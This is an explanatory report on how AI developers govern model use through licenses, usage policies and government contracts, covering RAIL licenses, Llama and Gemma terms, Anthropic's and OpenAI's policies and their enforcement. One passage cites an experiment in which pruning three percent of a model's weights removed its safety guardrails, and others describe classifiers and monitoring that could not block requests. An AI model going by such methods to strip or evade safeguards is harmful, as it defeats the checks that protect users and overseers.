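# Use restrictions in AI licenses, usage policies and government contracts as a form of AI governance

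## How private terms come to govern the use of AI models

Companies that develop AI models attach conditions to their use. A use restriction is a condition that forbids or limits what people may do with a model, as opposed to who may copy it or what it costs. The large developers restrict malware, fraud, impersonation, disinformation and weapons design, among other things. Some of these restrictions repeat the criminal law, but others cover legal conduct, for which the developer's terms may be the only rules.

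Developers have banned surveillance, for example, in three kinds of document. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, which compared the policies of 30 developers in 2024, noted that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab, specifically banned "military surveillance" in its model license. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers everyone who sends requests to its Claude models, bans tracking people without their consent. The US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) used Claude under a separate version of that policy. That version had a narrower ban, on the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

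The wording of a ban varies between documents, but it matters less than whom the ban binds, how that party agrees to it, and what the developer can do when somebody breaks it.

### A license that comes with the files

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models without the developer's help. A use-restricted license gives the downloader broad rights to copy and modify the files but forbids a list of uses. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are one family of such licenses.

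Meta's Llama models are licensed under a common structure. A separate document lists the forbidden uses, and a clause in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes that document part of the license. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees, without signing anything, not to use the model "or allow others to use" it for the listed purposes.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* exempts people who receive Llama as part of a finished product from Section 2 of the license. In the Llama 3.2 license, which has the same exemption, Section 2 sets commercial terms based on a company's number of monthly users. The exemption does not lift the license's bans on certain uses.

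After a breach, the developer can terminate the license and sue, but neither step removes the files from anyone's computer. Termination also affects only users who need a license, and it is unclear whether users do. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright probably does not protect model weights, so the developer may have had no rights to license. A claim for breach of contract might survive, but copyright preemption could bar it. Under this US doctrine, federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims.

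Meta's early experience is not encouraging for developers. The company sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

### A usage policy inside the terms of service

A hosted model runs on servers that belong to the developer or a partner, and customers access it over a network. A public usage policy usually lists the forbidden uses, and the terms of service make that policy binding.

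Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the agreement for businesses and software developers, incorporate the Usage Policy by reference. The customer accepts both by clicking to consent or by first using the service, whichever happens earlier. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) work in much the same way for individuals. Customers do not bargain over the terms, and Anthropic can change the commercial terms by posting a new version, which normally takes effect 30 days later.

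Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in ConductAtlas' tracker of such documents. Its broad surveillance clause forbids users from tracking a person's location, biometrics, online activity, communications or associations without consent, whether live or by analyzing data collected earlier. The clause gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples, and it also forbids building tools for these purposes. It allows tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account, and aggregated or anonymized analysis.

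If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. It can suspend a business customer merely on a reasonable belief that the customer or one of its users has broken the policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Terminating the contract for a material breach requires 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach.

Legal action is a last resort. Anthropic's terms require the two sides to spend 45 days trying to settle before they go to private arbitration, although either may seek a court order telling the other to stop. The terms also exclude indirect losses and cap most damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose a small firm spends $500 on access and uses it to track a former employee. On the face of the terms, the firm would owe Anthropic at most $500 for the breach. It would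 owe more only if the former employee sued Anthropic, because it would then have to pay for Anthropic's defense and any judgment, with no cap. Because damages are so limited, the developer's main leverage is the threat to cut off access.

### A contract with a large customer

Some customers are important enough to get different terms. Anthropic states in its public policy that it may tailor restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies, researchers and others whose plans conflict with the Llama license to send a detailed request.

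The Department of War's version of the Anthropic policy allowed much that ordinary customers may not do. As of January 2026, it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The parties that agreed to this policy were the companies whose platforms gave the department access to Claude, so even a restriction written for one customer can pass through an intermediary.

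A customer as large as the department can also refuse a developer's use restrictions. The department eventually insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic held that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

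When a customer breaks a negotiated term, the developer can in principle end the contract or sue, depending on what the two sides agreed, but it first has to find out about the breach. The court described the limit on the department as "purely contractual": Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model.

### Refusing service and going to law

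How a use restriction is enforced depends largely on who controls the computers the model runs on. A developer that hosts its own model can close a customer's account the day it discovers a breach, and a customer who objects has to bring the complaint. In January 2024, OpenAI closed the account of a customer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, without needing a judge to decide whether its usage policy was a valid contract.

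A developer that has published its weights must itself notice the misuse, identify the person responsible, find a court with jurisdiction over that person and persuade it that the license is enforceable. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, even where there was clear evidence of misuse.

The publisher also cannot rely on safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, because anyone who holds the weights can alter them. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2024 experiment in which pruning three percent of a model's weights removed its safety guardrails.

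Hosting also has limits. A host can act only on the misuse it detects, and detection means reading material that customers may regard as confidential. Even then, some misuse looks innocent, since an email written for a phishing scam can be identical to an honest one.

The Department of War's arrangement also shows that a developer can have little control over how a "hosted" model is used. Claude ran on partners' platforms, with a monitoring tool that scored requests for risk but could not block them. Anthropic could not see the scores. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to the model once it was inside a national security system. Although the weights had not been published, Anthropic had roughly the same ability to police use as Meta has with a downloaded copy of Llama, except that Anthropic knew who the customer was.

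### From the developer to the end user

Most commercial use of AI models involves several companies. For example, a firm might sell software that summarizes security-camera logs using Claude, which it buys access to through a cloud provider. If a shopkeeper subscribes and uses the software to follow one customer's movements for weeks, that breaks Anthropic's surveillance ban, although the shopkeeper may never have heard of Anthropic.

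Anthropic counts such people among its "users" and applies the policy to them. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and the shopkeeper's contract is with the software firm. The shopkeeper is therefore contractually bound by the ban only if the firm's own terms include an equivalent one. A flow-down clause addresses this by requiring each recipient to impose the same terms on the next. Anthropic's commercial terms instead make the software firm's access depend on how its users behave, which gives the firm a reason to police the shopkeeper, if it can.

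A developer can see less of how its model is used with each additional intermediary. It can examine a direct customer's account, but when a customer uses the model through a cloud provider, what the developer learns depends on its agreement with that provider. Klyman found that such agreements often include use restrictions, but that outsiders could not tell how far the agreements altered the published policy. The public may assume that the published policy applies to everyone, when the developer and its large customers know that it does not.

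Even complete access to an application's requests might not help much in detecting misuse. A request to list every time a man in a red coat entered the shop could come from a stalker or from someone investigating thefts. Anthropic's terms require business customers to answer reasonable questions about their use of the service, but this helps only if Anthropic already suspects something and the customer answers honestly.

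Developers can't see how a model is used after someone downloads its weights. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly re-upload models, or modified versions of them, under different licenses. Someone who downloads such a copy may never have seen the original restrictions, let alone agreed to them. Similarly, when a user posts a model's outputs online, a stranger who copies them has made no promise to the developer.

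### When private terms amount to a regime

Legal scholars use the term private ordering for rules that private parties, instead of a legislature, make through contracts, licenses and policies. Common examples are leases that forbid pets and website terms that forbid spam. The claim that private terms govern AI is stronger. It means that they form a de facto regime, a body of rules that functions as regulation although no legislature enacted it. For that to be true, the terms would have to cover most of the relevant activity, breaking them would have to have consequences, and there would have to be little public law on the same subject.

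Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined 86 generative AI tools and found that every one had online terms. They studied clauses on copyright, disputes and changes to the terms, so their result shows that these contracts are widespread, but not that they all forbid the same things. Restrictions on surveillance are less common. Klyman named five developers out of 30 that restricted it to some extent, and many developers outside that sample had no usage policy at all. A customer whom one company turns away can try another or download a model.

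The consequences of a breach vary just as much. Losing an account can ruin a business that depends on it, but someone running downloaded weights has little to fear from the developer. Terms can still influence those who face no penalty, since many companies will follow a clear rule if they know of it. Ordinary users are unlikely to know the terms. Newman and Sawicki cite an earlier study of online contracts in which 0.2 percent of internet users clicked through to the terms.

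Public law covers some restricted uses more fully than others. A developer's ban on fraud adds a private sanction to conduct that is already a crime. Political campaigning is lawful, but Klyman's survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited using their models for it while Google and Meta did not, so the rule a campaign faced depended on its choice of supplier. Surveillance is harder to classify. Anthropic defended its ban to the Department of War partly by arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A clause permitting all lawful uses treats existing law as the proper limit.

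So private terms come closest to being a governance regime when the provider hosts the model, can see what customers do, and few laws apply. Even then, whether they amount to one depends on facts that can't be learned from the documents, such as whether a court would enforce the terms against someone who ignores them and how often people ignore them.

Private terms also raise the question of who has the right to set the rules. Newman and Sawicki warn that suppliers may settle open policy debates in their own terms. The overwhelming majority of the terms they studied let the provider, but not the user, make changes at any time. Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes to separate good uses of AI from bad ones, though they concede that without enforceable terms developers have even fewer tools against misuse. Where no statute exists, a developer that drops a restriction also decides what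 its customers may do.

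## Licenses that restrict what downloadable models may be used for

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the license is nearly its only way to control how people use the model. Ordinary open-source licenses don't restrict use. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two of the most common licenses for AI models, let anyone use the files for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notices. RAIL licenses began as an alternative for developers who wanted some control.

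### From a proposal to BLOOM and Stable Diffusion

The group behind the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) formed in 2019 to campaign for use restrictions in AI licenses and contracts. Its members first circulated their argument as a paper in 2020. In the revised version, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) pointed out that nobody could enforce the many ethical guidelines companies had published, and that legislation, though enforceable, was slow. A developer worried about misuse could hold a model back, as OpenAI did when it first released only a much smaller version of GPT-2, but that also kept the full model from people with good uses for it. A license would let the developer share the model and still take legal action over misuse. Contractor and colleagues conceded that this works only if the owner can discover violations and is prepared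 to sue or go to arbitration.

RAIL's first licenses covered source code and finished software. In May 2022, BigScience, an open research collaboration, put a RAIL license on its multilingual language model, BLOOM (BigScience, 2022). The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted BLOOM's license for their own model, and in August BigScience published OpenRAIL-M, a general version that any developer could attach to any model. The "M" stands for model, rather than data or source code. RAIL uses "open" to mean that people can get the model free of charge and pass it on under their own terms, as long as they keep the use restrictions.

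### OpenRAIL-M, clause by clause

The license that BigScience (2022) published for general use gives anyone an "irrevocable" right to copy, modify, publish and sublicense the model, anywhere and forever. A second grant covers patents that contributors hold on the model. Both grants are subject to the license's other terms, including the use restrictions.

The restrictions also cover derivatives, which include modified versions of the model and any new model trained on the original's output to perform similarly, a technique called distillation. Distribution includes offering the model through a website or programming interface, so a company can't avoid the restrictions by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access.

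An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. Users may not use the model to break any applicable law, exploit minors, harass or "disparage" others, impersonate people without their consent, or spread verifiable falsehoods in order to harm someone. They may not publish its text without labeling it as machine-generated. They also may not use it to fully automate decisions that damage someone's legal rights, give medical advice, or generate information for use in law enforcement or asylum cases, such as predictions of who will commit a crime.

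Some of these bans depend on what the user intends. The two on discrimination also cover uses with an unintended discriminatory effect, so a recruiter whose screening tool rejects older applicants could be in breach without knowing it. The list does not mention weapons, warfare or malware, so it bans those uses only where they are already illegal.

The flow-down clause is meant to make the list of bans bind everyone who later receives the model. Suppose a company adapts an OpenRAIL-M model to write customer emails and sells access to the result. It may set its own price and most of its own terms, but it must include the 13 bans in its customer agreement "as an enforceable provision". It must also notify customers of the bans, give them a copy of the license and require them to comply. A customer who passes the model on takes on the same duties.

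BigScience's license is much weaker on what happens after a breach. It has no clause that ends the license when someone uses the model in a forbidden way. Its only termination clause applies to patent lawsuits over the model, and it ends only the patent license. To act against misuse, a licensor would have to sue for breach of contract or argue that the "irrevocable" copyright license never covered the forbidden use. BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the license provides no technical means of doing so.

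BigCode, a related project that builds models for writing software, fixed part of this problem in a later version of the license. It removed the word "irrevocable" from the grant and made compliance with the bans "a condition to the grants". Someone who breaks a condition may have no license and so infringe copyright, whereas someone who breaks a promise is liable only under contract law. The copyright claim requires that copyright protect model weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt.

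### What Meta and Google changed

Company licenses borrow from this design but give the company more control. Meta's list for Llama 4, released in April 2025, is longer and more specific than BigScience's. It prohibits military uses, espionage, weapon development, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. It also forbids users from removing safety measures, passing off the model's output as human work, or concealing known dangers from their own customers. Meta is more lenient than BigScience on medicine, forbidding only unlicensed practice. A doctor could use Llama 4 to interpret a blood test, but OpenRAIL-M, read literally, would prohibit that.

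Google wrote similar terms for its Gemma family of open-weight models, and they still apply to every version before Gemma 4. The *Gemma Terms of Use* closely follow OpenRAIL-M in places, including the flow-down clause and the definition of a derivative. A separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), lists the forbidden uses.

| | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
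| Location of the forbidden uses | Attached to the license | Separate policy on Meta's website | Separate policy on Google's website |
| Power to change the list | None stated | None stated, but the policy directs readers to the "most recent copy" online | Google may update it "from time to time" |
| Duties when passing the model on | Put the bans in one's own agreement, give notice and supply the license | Supply the license and do not allow others to use the model for forbidden purposes | Put the bans in one's own agreement, give notice and supply the terms |
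| Consequence of a forbidden use | No termination clause | Meta may terminate, and the user must then delete the model | Google may terminate, and the user must then delete the model and all derivatives |
| Remote restriction | Reserved | Not mentioned | Reserved |

For anyone building a product, the most important difference between these licenses is whether the licensor can later change the list of banned uses. A company that adopted an OpenRAIL-M model in 2022 agreed to a fixed list of 13 bans, while one that adopted Gemma in 2024 accepted a list that Google could lengthen. Meta's terms are less clear because neither the license nor the policy specifies whether a revised list binds people who downloaded the model under an earlier one.

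Meta also attached conditions unrelated to harmful use. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Anyone who distributes a product containing the model must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses it to improve another model and then distributes that model must start its name with "Llama". People and companies based in the European Union receive no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, although they may use finished products that contain them. A developer who dislikes the license may be objecting mainly to these conditions rather than to its use restrictions.

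### The objections to the drafting

OpenRAIL-M requires companies to make the bans enforceable but doesn't specify who may enforce them. In 2023, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell illustrated the problem with a hypothetical case in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a stranger online. Mitchell could not tell from the license whether the stranger or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company had to. The duty to "require" users to comply might mean anything from adding a line to the terms of service to filing a lawsuit.

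RAIL answers that enforcement is up to whoever licenses the model, and that the bans deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because somebody always could. This addresses whether the original licensor has to sue, but not whether a victim may. Mitchell agreed that a credible legal threat deters people who read the terms and whom a licensor could find. That describes a company with a legal department, but not an anonymous harasser. Mitchell thought a stronger license could oblige downstream developers to enforce the bans and report suspected violations, and could allow victims to sue.

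The bans themselves can be just as unclear. A harsh restaurant review arguably disparages the owner. RAIL invites people whose harmless use falls under a ban to ask the licensor for an exception, which might suit a hospital but is a lot to ask of everyone who wants help writing a review. BigCode's redraft is a better answer because its bans are more precise, partly because they forbid less. It forbids only intentional disparagement, limits the medical ban to advice meant to replace a professional's, and limits the ban on law enforcement and asylum uses to fully automated decisions. It also drops the language about discriminatory effects, so the recruiter with the faulty screening tool would no longer breach the discrimination clauses.

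A list of forbidden uses conflicts with open source however it is worded, because the free-software movement's first freedom is to run a program for any purpose. RAIL does not claim otherwise, and its own comparison chart separates its licenses from Apache and MIT by their use restrictions. Supporters argue that the realistic alternative may be no release at all. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers without the means to commission a custom agreement often have to choose between releasing their work with no restrictions and not releasing it.

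That argument supports the first developer's choice, but the flow-down clause also binds later developers who would have chosen differently. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, written for models derived from Stable Diffusion, includes a section on prohibited uses to stay compatible with Stable Diffusion's license. Its publisher warns that this section means "this is not a free software license" and recommends against using the license for anything other than Stable Diffusion derivatives. The dispute is partly about whether such licenses count as free or open source, which matters in the European Union because the AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

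Downstream users also face practical burdens. A three-person startup that adapts an OpenRAIL-M model has to write the license's bans into its customer terms and decide what "requiring" compliance involves. It must also make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, even if it has spent months testing an older one. BigCode dropped the update requirement and allows downstream developers to substitute "similar" restrictions that accomplish the same purpose. This gives the startup more freedom, but it has to judge whether its own wording is similar enough.

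These problems get worse when a product combines several components. The GPL, a family of open-source licenses, requires people who share modified software to share it on the same terms, so a developer who builds on GPL code may be unable to add OpenRAIL's bans. McDuff and colleagues expect that a product combining models under different RAIL licenses will most likely have to obey the stricter set of restrictions. The stricter set isn't always obvious. OpenRAIL-M restricts medical advice more than Llama 4's policy does, but restricts military use less, so a product containing models under both would have to follow each list wherever it is stricter.

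### Standardized customization

McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization" as a remedy. Developers would choose from a shared menu of clauses with fixed wording, much as authors choose among Creative Commons licenses. A menu would let a robotics company and a medical laboratory address their different concerns. The wording would be fixed because few developers can draft a legal clause or tell two similar ones apart. One of the four developers the researchers interviewed said that licensing was "not our expertise", and RAIL advises against modifying the restrictions without consulting a legal expert.

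The group built a license generator on this principle and opened it to the public in March 2024. A user decides whether the license is for research only, proprietary use or open use, then selects what it covers (a model, source code or an application). Every license contains the same 10 clauses, and the user can add any of 15 optional ones.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that people made 308 licenses in 14 months, excluding obvious tests. Research-only licenses were the most common type. More than half of the licenses covered a model and nearly half covered source code, with some covering both. Users generally chose more restrictions for models than for code. Projects that adopted the licenses included salmon monitoring and autonomous driving.

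The mandatory clauses appear in all 308 licenses by design, so they reveal nothing about what people wanted. They include bans on discrimination, deliberate disinformation, predicting crime, unaccredited medical advice, and weaponry or warfare. The optional clauses are more informative:

| Optional clause | Share of licenses |
|---|---|
| Intentionally deceiving or misleading others | 25% |
| Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | 24% |
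| Breaking any applicable law | 23% |
| Harassment, threats or bullying | 21% |
| Harmful use of personal information | 20% |
| Malware | 19% |
| Discrimination in jobs, credit or housing | 18% |
| Unlabeled machine-generated content | 18% |
| Damaging someone's reputation | 18% |
| Building military or nuclear weapons | 17% |
| Academic dishonesty | 17% |
| Military surveillance | 16% |
| Activities that risk death or injury, including those involving controlled substances | 14% |
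| Medical advice without human validation | 14% |
| Activities that risk death or injury, including inciting violence | 13% |

McDuff and colleagues suggest that few people chose the clauses on death and injury because it is hard to imagine a text generator causing either. Redundancy may also explain some of the low figures, since anyone who had already banned "weaponry or warfare" in the mandatory section had little reason to add a clause about building weapons. The same goes for medical advice.

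About half of the generator's users customized their clauses, and the rest accepted the standard set. This suggests demand for choice, although the sample is only 308 licenses, made by people who had sought out a tool for writing restrictive licenses. Generated licenses can still vary widely, since 15 optional clauses allow 32,768 combinations, but the wording of each clause is identical. A developer combining two generated licenses can therefore add their lists of clauses together, whereas comparing Meta's terms with BigScience's takes legal judgment. This benefit depends on the big developers using the shared wording, and they have mostly written their own.

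### A shrinking share of a growing market

The same 2025 study also covers 1,704,180 model listings on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files. Almost 650,000 had a license, and more than a million had no stated terms. RAIL licenses accounted for 12.1 percent and open-source licenses such as Apache, MIT, BSD and the GPL for 61.5 percent. These must be percentages of the licensed listings, because 61.5 percent of all listings would exceed the number with any license. That means roughly 78,000 listings had use restrictions and roughly 400,000 had open-source terms.

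The number of restricted listings has grown, but their share of licensed listings fell sharply after January 2024. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing. Their earlier study found RAIL licenses on 1 percent of licensed repositories in September 2022, 10 percent in January 2023 and 24 percent, or 41,700, in January 2024. By 2025, the number of restricted listings had nearly doubled, while the number of licensed listings had almost quadrupled.

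The two studies may have classified licenses differently. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues counted Llama 2's license separately, but in 2025 they treated all licenses with use restrictions as RAIL licenses. If the 12.1 percent includes Llama, the fall should be measured from 26 percent and is steeper. If that figure excludes some company licenses, part of the fall could be due to a move from RAIL's wording to the companies' own.

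The number of listings is also a poor measure of how many developers chose restrictions. Image generators were the most common type of RAIL-licensed model in 2024 because of Stable Diffusion, and anyone who published a modified version of it had to keep its use restrictions. Listings don't show how many people use a model either. In 2024, RAIL licenses ranked second by number of repositories but fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

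### The move to Apache and MIT

Decisions by the major developers also suggest a move away from use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1, the reasoning model that followed, under the MIT license. Other Chinese developers were divided as of 2025. Alibaba used open-source licenses for its Qwen models, while MiniMax-01 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large came with use restrictions. Stable Diffusion is a partial exception, since it went from a restricted license to an open-source one and back. McDuff and colleagues attribute such reversals to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court.

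For two years Google enforced, or at least reserved the right to enforce, its own terms for Gemma models, but it dropped them for new models in April 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma release under Apache 2.0 and presented the change as a benefit to developers, who could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on local machines, which Hugging Face (2026) also listed under Apache 2.0. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the license as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old".

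Meta's much larger Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, is harder to classify. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. Such conditions determine whether Meta releases a model but do not in themselves limit how people use it afterward.

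For the models that have switched, the license no longer restricts use. Using Gemma 4 to harass a neighbor may break the law, but it does not violate Google's license. A company that runs both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 still has to avoid a list of forbidden uses when it uses Gemma 3.

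## Usage policies for hosted models and how providers act on breaches

Some developers have dropped use restrictions from their downloadable models, but Anthropic and OpenAI have made the rules for their hosted models more detailed. New versions of both companies' usage policies took effect in November 2026. Because they host the models, the companies can enforce these rules without going to court.

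### How a policy binds customers, and who can change it

The terms of service that make a usage policy binding can also impose other rules. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, incorporate a list of supported countries, so a company in an unsupported country breaches the terms by using Claude even for a harmless purpose.

Anthropic can change these rules on its own, normally with 30 days' notice, or immediately in response to a change in the law. A customer who wants different wording needs a document signed by both sides. New rules don't apply to past conduct, and customers may leave at any time without giving a reason. That right may be of little use to a company that has spent a year building a product on Claude, since it would have about a month to rebuild the product on another model.

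Under Anthropic's terms, the company also does not give up a right by failing to use it, so a customer can't treat an unpunished breach as permission to repeat it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) let the company withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", so a customer could lose an account over conduct that no rule mentions.

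### What the first survey found

Klyman's 2024 study was the first systematic survey of AI developers' usage policies. Klyman read 30 developers' policies line by line and recorded every distinct use they prohibited, which produced 127 categories. Anthropic's policy included 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's included 46 each, and the policy of Writer, a smaller startup, included only 14.

The policies most often covered deceptive and abusive content, with disinformation and harassment each appearing in 26 of the 30. Only nine policies mentioned political content, eight medical advice, seven weapons, and seven surveillance, though Klyman discussed only five developers by name on surveillance. So in 2024 most of the developers had no explicit rule on several of the uses that worry lawmakers most.

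These counts measure wording more than strictness. Klyman recorded a category only where the policy used nearly identical language, so a developer that banned "all illegal activity" was not recorded as banning illegal arms sales. Anthropic's total of 69 may mean only that its drafters gave more examples.

Klyman also found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers, only three of the ten developers assessed did so.

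### Weapons, surveillance, elections and automated decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI now have explicit rules on all four of these uses, but the rules differ.

| | Anthropic, effective November 12, 2026 | OpenAI, effective November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans designing, making or testing weapons, and software that aims or fires them | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones |
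| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without their consent, live or from stored data | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorization, and live biometric identification in public |
| Police work | Bans making or suggesting law enforcement decisions | Requires OpenAI's approval |
| Elections | Bans deception, voter suppression and disruption, but not campaigning as such | Bans political campaigning and lobbying as well as interference |
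| Automated decisions about people | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure to whoever the decision affects | Requires human review |

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict weapons-related activities rather than whole industries. Anthropic makes this explicit, so a missile manufacturer could use Claude to run its payroll but not to write targeting software. Anthropic bans acquiring ordinary weapons only where that is illegal, while OpenAI's ban on "procurement" has no such limit and, read literally, covers a hunter who asks which rifle to buy. OpenAI is unlikely to close an account over that, but the clause is so short and broad that the decision is left to the company. Meta's April 2025 list of prohibited uses for Llama 4 goes further and bans all military use, although it governs a model that people can download.

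Anthropic's and OpenAI's surveillance rules differ most clearly for police. Suppose a detective wants to identify a thief from yesterday's shop footage. Anthropic rules this out in advance by prohibiting facial recognition without the person's consent, and it separately prohibits using Claude to suggest whom to investigate. OpenAI's specific ban on biometric identification covers only live identification, but the detective's department would need the company's approval for any law enforcement use, which OpenAI decides customer by customer.

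Several of OpenAI's other bans closely follow the European Union AI Act's list of prohibited practices, such as inferring employees' emotions or predicting crime from profiling alone. These bans add little for companies already subject to the Act, but elsewhere they may be the only rules against these practices.

Anthropic and OpenAI both banned campaigning at the time of Klyman's survey, but their election policies have since diverged. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic's new policy drops its blanket ban on personalized vote targeting. A campaign can now use Claude to write a truthful leaflet for first-time voters, which OpenAI's policy, as written, forbids. If the campaign invents a local newspaper and publishes the leaflet there as news, it breaches both policies.

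Anthropic and OpenAI both require human review of some automated decisions, such as when a landlord has a model rank rental applications. Anthropic requires the reviewer to have relevant training or experience and the authority to change the ranking. It also requires the landlord to tell applicants that AI was involved, which OpenAI's policy does not mention. Anthropic lists 11 areas where its rule applies, including credit, hiring, insurance and public benefits. It waives the review for some decisions that wholly favor the person, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but a partial payment still requires review. OpenAI's policy has no such exemption.

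A provider can hardly check compliance with this rule. It sees the same request to rank applicants whether the landlord's employee studies the ranking or just clicks "approve", because that step happens outside its systems. Disclosure is just as hard to check, so these requirements work mainly on businesses that want to comply.

### How the rules have changed since 2021

OpenAI moved from reviewing developers' apps in advance to monitoring them afterward, according to its changelog, which goes back to February 2021. Developers once had to submit their apps for review and wait for approval. OpenAI ended the wait in October 2022 and two weeks later, in November, replaced the registration requirement with automated and manual monitoring. ChatGPT launched that November, and reviewing every use in advance would have been impractical at the scale that followed.

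In January 2024 OpenAI removed its explicit ban on military use. The changelog describes that revision only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service, so a customer who relied on it would have missed the revision's most contested change. The company kept restrictions on weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect in October of that year, banned developing, procuring and using weapons in the same words as the current version.

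OpenAI's November 2026 policy again requires prior approval for the most sensitive uses, namely national security, intelligence and law enforcement. OpenAI may exempt these customers from other rules, but they must still keep human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic has had an exception for governments since at least its June 2024 policy, so both companies now apply published rules to nearly everyone and negotiated terms to some governments.

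OpenAI and Anthropic both describe much of what they changed in 2026 as clarification. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) uses the term for its rules on training other models, young people and high-stakes uses, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) uses it for most of that year's revisions. A clarification can still matter a great deal to a customer who had read the old rule differently.

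Anthropic made some revisions to its usage policy in response to misuse it had found. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. This already broke the policy, but the relevant rules were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic collected them in one section that covers both political and commercial deception. That section prohibits, for example, a company from setting up supposedly independent review sites so that chatbots will recommend its products.

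Other revisions respond to the models' new abilities. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the equipment loses its connection to Anthropic, it must stop or stay in a safe state. Anthropic also removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses, according to Rijo, and banned sustained, needless abuse of its models.

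### From an automated flag to an appeal

Most enforcement begins before anyone breaks a rule. Developers often filter training data with their policies in mind and train models to refuse requests that would violate those policies, as Klyman describes. Someone who asks for help writing a phishing email may get a refusal from the model and never hear from the provider.

The next layer is automated classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of prohibited use. Some work in real time and can block an answer. Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy. A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask similar questions about the same software flaw. Security and life science professionals can apply to Anthropic for access with adjusted safeguards.

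Classifiers can sort more conversations than any staff could read. Human review is slow and expensive, but some cases need a person to weigh the context. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, and its Threat Intelligence team investigates organized operations.

A provider that finds a breach chooses a penalty, from a warning to a closed account. When Anthropic suspends a business customer, it must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. A serious violation can lead straight to a ban. Anthropic also reports child sexual abuse material to the relevant authorities, and OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

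Users who think OpenAI penalized them by mistake can appeal, but OpenAI also decides the appeal, and a business whose product depends on the model may lose customers while it waits. OpenAI's policy also bans "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who probes a model for dangerous behavior and plans to publish the results could lose access. Klyman warned in 2024 that rigorous enforcement could block researchers' access and limit beneficial uses.

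### What 11.4 million banned accounts can show

Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. These bans show that the company routinely enforces its terms, while there is no similar evidence that the licenses for downloadable models are routinely enforced.

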